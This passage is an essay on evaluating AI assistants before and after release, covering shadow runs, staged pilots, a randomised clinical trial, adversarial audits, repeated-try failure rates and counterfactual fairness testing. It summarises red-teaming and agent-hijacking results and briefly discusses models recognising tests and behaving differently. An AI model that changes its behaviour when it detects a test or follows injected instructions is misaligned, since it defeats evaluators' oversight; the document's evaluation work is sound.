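Shadow running uses real requests without letting the assistant affect anyone. The bank's staff answer customers as usual, the assistant drafts its own replies out of sight, and reviewers compare the two. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a similar study in Rwanda. The researchers plan to record community health workers' consultations with patients in two districts and use them to assess how helpful a language model could be.

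A shadow run is a good check on what the assistant would say to real customers, whose messages contain spelling mistakes and leave out facts. It is much less useful for predicting what customers would do, because they never see the assistant's drafts and so can't misread or over-trust them. The comparison with staff replies also gets weaker after the first reply, because the customer's next message answers the member of staff.

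A limited release fills that gap while keeping the possible damage small. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports for Becker's Hospital Review on an AI from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. It can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, and physicians check its work in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued.
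2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, started more cautiously. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. The drugs treat conditions such as diabetes and depression, where a mistake could do more harm than it would in choosing an acne cream.

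Finding no serious errors in the first stage would be reassuring but not conclusive. If physicians found none in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since an AI with that rate would get through 100 patients without a serious error about 5% of the time. Reviewing prescriptions also doesn't show whether patients used them properly or got better. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from launch and states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

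The bank could release its hardship assistant in the same way, with staff approving each reply for the first 100 customers. It would also need stopping rules. If even one reply promising a pause reaches a customer, the bank might close the assistant to new users until the team has found the cause. The bank should set these rules before launch, as it does its pass marks. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority supports firms' live testing of AI.

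### A randomised trial in Kenya

Testers need a comparison group to learn what would have happened without the assistant, because a limited release shows only what happened to the people who used it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a comparison group in 16 clinics belonging to Penda Health, a Kenyan company. The tool read clinicians' notes during the visit and offered advice, which they were free to ignore.

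The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who has just learned something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

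Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool.

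The results were much better for clinicians' work than for patient recovery. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network, where an almost identical tool improved notes and reduced errors. A hospital might have concluded from either study alone that patients would recover more often with the tool. That may be true, but the trial could not detect an improvement in recovery.

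The trial also shows that good advice can go unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Penda had already worked on this problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its efforts to have the tool step in at key decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts. A test of the advice alone would have given the tool a high score and missed how clinicians responded.

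### Cost, delay and other objections

Cost is a serious objection to a full trial. The Kenyan team estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial. Few banks or hospitals could run a trial that size for each product. Tests with paid participants are much cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have added a good deal to the cost. A bank could learn a lot from 50 people and a few well-chosen scenarios.

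A related complaint is that results arrive late. The Oxford results appeared some 16 months after the last participant finished, by which time many people had moved on to newer models. But collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and a bank testing its own assistant doesn't have to wait for a journal to publish the results. Delay is harder to avoid when the outcome takes a long time to measure, such as whether customers are still in arrears after six months.

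Exposing people to an unproven system raises an ethical problem, particularly if they are ill or in debt. Supporters answer that an ordinary launch exposes far more people, usually with less supervision and no comparison group. That is a good reason to run the test, but not to start with vulnerable customers. The bank can begin with actors and invented accounts, then move to real customers who have agreed to take part and can reach a person at any time. Even then, it must test some failures only in simulations, such as a false promise that the debt is gone, because testing them on real people would be unethical.

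The model may also change before the trial ends. Enrolment in Kenya took about 12 weeks, longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before it retires a model. A bank can ask its supplier to keep one version available for the length of a trial, but the supplier may refuse. If the model changes, the measured failure rate applies only to the old version. Findings about customers should last longer, since people will go on leaving out the lost job whichever model they use. The team can turn such conversations into fixed cases and repeat a small test with people after each major update.

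A more recent worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. This is a bigger problem for exam-like tests than for realistic ones. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how OpenAI's health feature judges urgency. In a partial replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested other models on similar cases, both in an exam-like format and as ordinary patient messages without answer options. The format affected how often the models appeared to fail. That needn't mean they recognised a test, because having to pick a letter may make the task harder.

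The model might recognise a test because simulated customers are so polite and well organised, or because paid testers repeat phrases from their instructions. In a limited release the customers are real, so there is no test for it to recognise. The bank can compare those conversations with similar ones from its earlier tests. If the assistant promises pauses more often to customers than it did to testers, the tests missed something, whether or not the model had recognised them as tests.

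## Does a good score on fixed tests predict behaviour under pressure?

Suppose the bank's assistant passes 97% of its fixed cases. The argument for fixed suites depends on the assistant doing roughly as well with customers who argue, leave things out or repeat something false that a relative told them. Adversarial testers say fixed scores don't predict this, and their best-known evidence comes from medicine.

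### A health audit in which most right answers failed

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (*Nature Health*, July 2026), Pan, Jian and colleagues tested 15 language models with a set of attacking programs called DAS (for "dynamic, automatic and systematic"). The tests cover robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. The paper first circulated in August 2025 as *Beyond Benchmarks*, and the models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from mid-2025 or earlier.

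The robustness test starts from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median model scored 86%. Pan and colleagues then told the models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median to 80%, and kept that instruction for the rest of the test. For each model they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly, and a controlling program worked through each one:

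1. It picks one or more of six alterations and applies them to the original question.
2. The model answers the altered question.
3. If the answer is right, the program reviews the conversation so far and tries a different alteration or a combination.
4. It stops at the first wrong answer, or after five rounds.

A model therefore fails a question if it gives even one wrong answer in up to five rounds. The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had originally got right, and the most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The result was stable across three full runs on o3, with an average failure rate of 77% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

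Pan and colleagues also tested the six best models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions and marking criteria written by doctors. The program chose a criterion that the model's first reply had met, then rewrote the user's message to make the model miss it. This worked 76% of the time on average. The program altered each case only once, so repeated tries can't explain that figure. However, a reply counted as a failure if it missed the chosen criterion, even if it met all the others.

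The headline figures for the other three axes count quite different things.

| Axis | Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86% | Replies that complied with 81 plain requests that a model should refuse or strip of personal details |
| Bias | 81% | Clinical questions, out of 415, on which the most common answer in five runs changed after the program added one misleading hint |
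| Hallucination | 74% | Replies with false or unsafe content to 131 fixed prompts that had already tripped up older models |

The privacy figure comes from a fixed test with no attack. It shows a problem with the models, but an ordinary policy suite would have found it too. When Pan and colleagues added an instruction to follow privacy law, the figure fell to 67%. They then disguised the requests for the ten models that had improved enough to be worth attacking, and the average rate for those models rose to 91%.

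In the bias test, the 81% refers to hints such as a senior colleague's opinion. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer in only 24% of cases. The hallucination prompts had produced false answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every time, so the 74% can't be the rate for ordinary questions. The 74% also seems to include a correction for the automated detector's mistakes, because the averages for the two groups of models give about 67%.

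### One try and many tries

A failure rate over five tries can't be compared directly with a rate from one try. If an assistant has a 5% chance of failing on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − 0.95^n,

which is 23% for five tries and 92% for 50. Both 5% and 92% describe the same assistant. The bank needs the first to estimate how many ordinary customers will get a bad answer, and the second to estimate whether a fraudster with 50 tries will succeed.

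The 94% in the DAS audit is a cumulative failure rate over repeated tries. Five independent tries, each with a 43% chance of causing a failure, would produce the same rate. The actual chance per try was probably higher, since most models failed within three rounds.

In practice, tries are often not independent, because some questions are much more likely than others to make an assistant fail. The three assistants below all fail 5% of the time on average.

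| How the 5% arises | Chance of a failure if one question, picked at random, is repeated 50 times | Chance of a failure in 50 different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every question fails on 5% of tries | 92% | 92% |
| Half the questions fail on 10% of tries, the rest never | 50% | 92% |
| One question in 20 always fails, the rest never | 5% | 92% |

A suite that asks each question once gives about the same score for all three. To tell them apart, the bank has to run each question many times, which gets expensive. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five runs per prompt and uses the results, along with features of the prompts, to predict which prompts will fail only after many more runs. Testers can then use their extra runs on those prompts.

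Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each question's own probability of producing a bad output. They use these probabilities to separate three measures. Worst-query risk is the highest probability among all the questions. Behaviour frequency is the share of questions above a chosen probability. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when users ask every question once:

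1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, since a true risk of 1% could be forecast as anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a fixed test can still give some warning of failures that never happened during the test. The method assumes that live questions resemble the test questions, and the misuse forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt.

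Measures that allow many attempts also have a weakness, because almost every system fails eventually. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 250,000 attempts produced at least one success against each of 13 models, but far more against some than others. A bank comparing two models would therefore need to know how often attacks succeeded, since both models will probably have failed at least once.

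### Would a real user write that?

The bank also needs to know how often customers will send questions like the altered ones. Pan and colleagues rate how plausible each alteration is in real use.

| Alteration | What the program does | Does the right answer change? | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | Yes | Low |
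| Question inversion | Asks which options are *not* the best | Yes | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds wrong options that resemble the right one | No | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark, such as a relative's illness | No | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences that favour a wrong answer | No | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes one measurement impossible and adds an option saying the text contains an error | Yes | High |

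Pan and colleagues describe all six alterations as changing the right answer, but by their own descriptions three of them leave it unchanged. For the other three, it is misleading to say that a previously correct answer failed, because a model that gets an inverted question wrong has failed a new question rather than given up a right answer under pressure. Inversion was the most effective single alteration on MedQA, succeeding 60% of the time on average. The marking was strict, and in one example a model failed after selecting three of the four required options.

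Pan and colleagues may be right that a model which understood the medicine could handle an inverted question. But patients don't ask questions in this form, so the failure rate can't predict what will happen to them.

Cognitive bait is more relevant to the bank, because it resembles a customer writing that their sister got a six-month pause. Pan and colleagues contradict themselves about its effect on MedQA, calling it highly effective in their results and ineffective in their discussion. The HealthBench test used only alterations that they rate as medium or high in plausibility, so its 76% is the audit's most useful figure for a hospital.

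The most damaging inputs may also be uncommon. In *MedDialBench* (2026), five models held 7,225 dialogues with simulated patients. Patients who made things up lowered the models' diagnostic performance 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as patients who held things back. But Bean and colleagues found that people often hold things back, and making things up is presumably rarer. *Green Shielding* (2026) argues for testing this kind of ordinary variation separately from attacks.

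To turn a failure rate under pressure into a forecast, the bank has to weight it by how often the pressure occurs. Suppose 2% of customers repeat a false claim about the policy and the assistant gives in to half of them, while it fails 1% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2%.

A fixed suite with no false claims in it would have predicted a 1% failure rate, half the live rate. A report on adversarial testing that gave only the 50% failure rate would be much further from the average customer's experience. The bank can use old conversations with staff to estimate the share that include a false claim, which is 2% here.

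### Newer models and milder alterations

The models in the DAS audit are now old. The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It added false claims to medical questions without changing the right answer, and gave each model one try.

| What the model saw | Average accuracy | Originally right answers lost |
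|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 71.1% | |
| The question and one false claim for a wrong option | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| The question, a true claim for the right option and a false claim for each wrong one | 70.5% | 18.7% |

A single false sentence was enough to lose half of the right answers, so repeated tries and changed answers don't fully explain the DAS result. Some losses may be due to flaws in the questions, since clinicians reviewing a sample judged the original answer still right in only 84% of cases.

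The original score also poorly predicted which model would keep its correct answers under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, had the best accuracy on unaltered questions (83.5%) but lost 65.0% of its correct answers when one false claim was added. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored slightly lower (81.3%) but lost only 36.1%.

*MedMisBench* is itself a fixed test suite that gives every model the same cases. It exposed a weakness that older fixed suites had missed because they contained no misleading claims. The apparent difference between fixed and adaptive testing is therefore partly a difference in how hard the cases are, and the bank can add hard cases to its fixed suite.

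Milder alterations do less damage. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) added clutter typical of ordinary conversation, such as a loosely related fact, a user's mistaken belief or the question "Are you sure?" They tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. On HealthBench, the models then got wrong roughly 15% to 27% of what they had originally answered correctly, depending on the type of addition. Other answers went from wrong to right. A bank that copies this test should also rerun the unaltered questions to see how many answers change by chance.

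These losses and the 76% in the DAS audit both come from tests based on HealthBench. The models and scoring differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how the testers chose their alterations. The DAS program looked for a weak point in each reply, while Kondrup and colleagues added the same kinds of clutter throughout.

### Old tests against newly made ones

A more direct check keeps the system the same and changes only the tests. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* examined agents that encounter malicious instructions in the material they are working on. Against an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. That version resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, so the bank could easily have taken the low score to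 mean the agent was secure in general.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On 2026 models, *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) reports attack success of 0–1% when only the first turn counts and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. Extra tries alone could explain much of this increase, since a 1% chance of success per round becomes 14% over 15 independent rounds.

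A bank should therefore give little weight to a low failure rate on known tests when judging how its assistant will handle deliberate attacks, unless the testers also had time to adapt their attacks to the assistant's defences.

### From a bare model to a guarded product

The medical tests above used models on their own, and a finished product may do better. For example, a hospital's application could reject an impossible laboratory value with ordinary code before the model reads it. The bank could end a session after five refused requests. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, that limit alone cuts a fraudster's chance from 92% to 23%, provided the fraudster can't open a new session.

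Retrieval may also help, because the assistant reads a customer's claim that the bank offers six months alongside the current policy. This is closer to the condition in *MedMisBench* where the model also saw a true claim and lost 18.7% of its right answers instead of 51.5%. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% in that condition. But if retrieval returns last year's policy, the document will support the customer's mistake.

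Given the results on defences, the bank shouldn't assume that a filter will solve the problem. Checks in ordinary code are more likely to work, but they can't stop the assistant from describing the pause wrongly, so the bank still has to test for that in the finished product. Bare-model results are useful for deciding which failures to look for in the finished product, but not for estimating how often they will occur.

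### What a fixed score can predict

A bad score on a fixed test predicts behaviour under pressure better than a good score does. An assistant that promises a payment pause when a customer asks politely will probably also promise one when a customer insists. In the DAS privacy test, five models complied with more than 90% of the plain requests even with the added warning, so Pan and colleagues saw no need to attack them further.

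Fixed tests are also good at predicting known failures that recur in the same form. Commey relies on live monitoring to find new kinds.

Small variations in a fixed suite may offer some warning of behaviour under pressure. When Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct, the scores of Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 and MedGemma fell by more than 35%. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 then often failed at the first alteration, and MedGemma failed on almost every question. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90% after the change in instructions and lasted longest as the questions were altered. This pattern covers only a few models and nobody predicted it, but a bank could easily check for something similar.

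The best evidence on live use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Before releasing a new model, researchers had it answer a random sample of past conversations and counted the bad replies. They then compared this forecast, and one based on "challenging prompts" (real messages selected for being difficult), with what happened after release.

OpenAI's summary of the study covers the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, and the challenging prompts 54%, which is close to chance. The replay also estimated the actual rate more accurately in six of nine categories of forbidden content. These comparisons cover few categories, and one comparison of errors in the full paper covers only four.

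Replaying old messages is a fixed test too, because the messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. The two forecasts differed mainly in how the researchers chose the cases. OpenAI points out that evaluations built around a known problem tend to over-represent the contexts where it has already appeared. A suite of hard cases can show that a failure is possible, but a random sample of real conversations is much better for estimating how common it will be.

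A bank launching its first assistant has no customer conversations with an assistant to replay. It can use old chats with human staff, although customers may write differently to a machine. Past messages also won't include the tricks that fraudsters invent after launch.

### A study that would settle the rest

The missing evidence is a study that runs both fixed and adversarial tests on the same deployed application and then tracks its incidents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper about agents, argues for judging tests by predictive validity, meaning how well a test's rankings predict rankings on new cases. It proposes criteria for predictive validity but doesn't test them.

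*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) provides part of a design for studying this question. The researchers fixed their predictions for a new version of a live conversational assistant before any user saw it, then compared them with the results of randomised experiments. However, they predicted engagement, which may be high even when the assistant makes a customer a false promise.

For the hardship assistant, the study could work like this:

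1. The bank runs its fixed suite and an adversarial campaign with a stated budget on the finished assistant, then repairs what they find.
2. It runs both again on the repaired version and records a predicted failure rate for each risk.
3. After release, reviewers who haven't seen the predictions check a random sample of conversations and every complaint for six months.
4. The bank compares the incidents with both sets of predictions.

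The second round of testing matters because a fault that the bank repairs before launch will never cause an incident. Without a retest, the method that found the fault would seem to have raised a false alarm.

One assistant isn't enough to settle the question, so several firms would have to use the same definitions and pool their results. Even with 17 applications, the number in Singapore's pilot, a correlation between test scores and incident rates would need to be about 0.48 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Successive versions of each application would add data, although versions of one product are likely to share faults.

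Such a study would work best for mistakes that affect ordinary customers, who can report them. Attacks are harder to count because successful fraudsters won't report them, and six months without a known attack may only mean that nobody skilled has tried.

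## Do fairness tests find the bias that matters in use?

An assistant that treats every group alike in short test prompts may still treat them differently in real conversations. Zhou defines bias in regulated software as systematic differences in behaviour between groups, where clinically or operationally relevant factors don't justify those differences. To measure them, testers need an outcome they can count. Suppose the bank extends its hardship assistant to read each request and recommend to staff whether to approve a payment pause.

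### Comparing groups and changing one detail

Parity testing compares outcomes between groups. The simplest measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = approval rate of one group / approval rate of the reference group.

The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' hiring rates as a sign of possible bias that someone should investigate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 majority applicants and 30 of 100 minority applicants, the ratio is 0.6. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rough check on hiring procedures. Their guidelines added that smaller differences could also count as signs of bias if they were statistically and practically significant, so passing the check did not prove that a procedure was fair.

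The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If the assistant approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the assistant refuses the second group four times as often.

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. Other parity measures in IMDA's guidelines compare the assistant's decisions with correct ones. The true positive rate is the share of qualifying customers whom the assistant approves, and the false positive rate is the share of non-qualifying customers whom it approves. IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates across groups when the main aim is to avoid missing people who qualify, especially if staff can catch the wrong approvals. A bank that wants the assistant to be equally strict and equally lenient with each group has to match both rates, which is harder.

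Perturbation testing changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the outcome changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the usual measure is the decision-flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. This rate shows that the detail had an effect but not who was worse off. The same limitation applies to the DAS audit's finding that 24% of answers changed with the patient's identity. IMDA also recommends reading the explanations, because the assistant might approve both versions but justify one with a stereotype.

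Parity testing needs known groups, verified correct decisions, and enough approvals and refusals in each group. IMDA recommends perturbation testing when group or decision labels are missing, as they often will be for a new product.

In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Asenion combined the two approaches on MIND Interview's hiring tool, which scores candidates' answers to interview questions. Asenion invented candidates who gave the same answers but differed in sex, race or both, then compared the groups' impact ratios under the four-fifths rule. That rule is lenient for such data, because a ratio of 0.85 would pass even though the answers were identical and the tool was favouring some candidates for their sex or race.

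### Building a pair from text

A tester can state the attribute ("I'm a 45-year-old woman"), use a name that suggests it, or use a proxy, a detail associated with a group, such as a language or neighbourhood. Stating the attribute is the clearest method but the least natural, since few customers mention their ethnicity when asking about a card payment.

Names are more natural but carry other information. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, point out that a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs" reveals marital status. They used at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and sex, so a few unusual names couldn't determine the result. IMDA advises changing one detail at a time, then testing combinations such as sex and caring responsibilities, because some bias appears only when the two occur together.

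Changing one detail can make a test case unrealistic. For example, a message about maternity pay running out makes little sense if the tester only replaces "Sarah" with "David". Yu, Park and Moon (2026) argue more generally in *PopResume* that inserting an attribute into a finished résumé breaks the attribute's usual links with age, education and address. They instead generated 60,800 résumés from US population statistics, so that these details occur together roughly as they do in real life.

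The change can also alter the right answer. A doctor may order a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with stomach pain, but not for most men with the same symptom. A test that counted this difference as bias would penalise correct answers. An expert should therefore decide, before the test runs, which answers should stay the same and which should change.

### The bank's 400 pairs

Suppose the bank writes two versions of each of 400 hardship requests, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. The assistant recommends approval for 240 of the A versions and 224 of the B versions.

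| | B version approved | B version refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| A version refused | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 224 | 176 | 400 |

The approval rates are 60% and 56%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93. The assistant easily passes the four-fifths rule.

McNemar's test uses only the 32 pairs in which the decisions differ. If the names made no difference, about 16 of these pairs should favour each group. Instead, 24 favour A and 8 favour B. The test statistic is

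(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8.0,

and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 0.005. Some testers apply a small correction, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) do in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. This lowers the statistic to 7.0 and raises the probability to about 0.008, which leads to the same conclusion.

The two results are compatible. The impact ratio shows that the gap is modest compared with the approval rates. McNemar's test shows that the gap is probably real, and because the requests are otherwise identical, the names must have caused it. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the bank had compared two unrelated sets of 400 customers with the same approval rates, a gap this size would have arisen by chance about a quarter of the time.

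Neither result is enough to judge how serious the bias is. The gap is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.7. If group B made 10,000 requests a year and the gap held in live use, the assistant would recommend about 400 more refusals than if those customers had group A names. Even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough pairs. The ratio is unreliable when there are very few customers. For example, six approvals out of ten in one group and four out of ten in the other give a failing ratio of 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

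Some of the 32 flips would probably happen even if the bank sent the same message twice. Random flips should fall about equally in both directions, so McNemar's test allows for them, but the 8% flip rate includes them. The test also assumes the pairs are independent, so if the bank made its 400 pairs by rewording 40 stories, it would have to group the pairs by story in the analysis.

### Bias that simple prompts miss

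The bank's result applies to the prompts it used. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* how much the choice of prompts can matter. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

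Karvonen and Marks found that, with simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps, about 12 points, favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

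Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description of itself to test whether it caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

These scenarios were still simpler than real hiring, since they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models are now old. But they are a clear warning that the bank could find no bias when it sends a pair of one-line messages to the bare model, yet find a gap when the same names appear in a full conversation with its instructions and policy documents.

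The four later studies described here repeat parts of this work, but not the comparison between simple and realistic prompts. Their results differ on who benefits. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the women higher on average, by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, although the difference for Llama 3.3 was too small to rule out chance.

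Gao and colleagues used real job advertisements to test 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

The result of a fairness test can depend on the outcome tested as well as the model. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions "empathetic". When a separate test used the same adjectives in both versions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter.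 An employer that tested only interview decisions might conclude that its tool favours women and miss that it suggests paying them less.

The bank therefore can't assume which group its assistant will favour, or that a result for one kind of decision holds for another. It also needs to test any remedy. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and sex made no meaningful difference. Deleting the names removed nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to process 42% of the résumés.

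Deleting names may work less well when other clues remain. In Tan, Khoo and colleagues' *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models assessed résumés that had no names but listed languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of different groups in Singapore. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped reveal sex. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked highest on average, while résumés with details typical of Malay and Indian women usually ranked near the bottom. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details and describe the results as a measure of vulnerability, not of discrimination in real hiring.

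### Mortgage decisions and the reasons behind them

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested lending decisions with 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. One application in each pair was a real US application from a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The other kept the applicant's finances but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models decided whether to approve each application and chose reasons for any refusal from a standard list.

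Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions clearly more often. All four rows of the table show a significant difference under McNemar's test. Some of the approval rates in the table were calculated from refusal rates.

| Model and neighbourhoods | Approved, minority version | Approved, White version | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hispanic, New York | 45.3% | 66.0% | 0.69 |
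| Llama-Open-Finance 8B, Hispanic, New York | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Black, New York | 31.3% | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, Black, Georgia | 53.2% | 54.5% | 0.98 |

The four-fifths rule would flag the two Llama models but not Qwen, even though changing only the neighbourhood lowered Qwen's approval rate by six percentage points.

Mistral looks almost fair in this table, but it gave different reasons for refusing the minority and White versions of applications. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute that reason. The finance-trained Llama model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompts contained no credit information.

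Instructions meant to reduce bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

The gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The models might have relied more on the neighbourhood because the prompts lacked credit scores and savings, and the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents outright. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on, and tested none of the larger models that a lender would be more likely to use. But their method would work on a lender's own system, and the results are a good reason to compare explanations as well as decisions.

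A human reviewer may not solve the problem. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The bank's staff would also see only one version of each request, so they couldn't tell that the assistant would have treated the same customer differently under another name.

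### When the difference may be justified

A common objection is that groups can differ in ways that matter to the decision. In this invented example, more customers in group A meet the conditions for a payment pause.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Customers who qualify | 350 | 250 |
| Qualifying customers approved | 315 (90%) | 225 (90%) |
| Other customers approved | 15 (10%) | 25 (10%) |
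| All approvals | 330 (66%) | 250 (50%) |
| Share of approvals that were correct | 95% | 90% |

The impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet the assistant approves qualifying customers at the same rate in both groups, and the rate for customers who don't qualify is also the same in both. The groups still differ in the last row, where an approval in group B is more likely to be a mistake. IMDA cites a mathematical result that no system can satisfy all the usual fairness measures at once, so the bank has to decide which matter most.

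The objection is valid but incomplete, because someone has to decide who "qualifies". If the correct answers come from past staff decisions, and staff used to doubt group B's paperwork more often, the test will count those biased decisions as correct. The policy itself may also be unfair. For example, requiring a letter from an employer could exclude many people with casual jobs, who may be mostly in group B.

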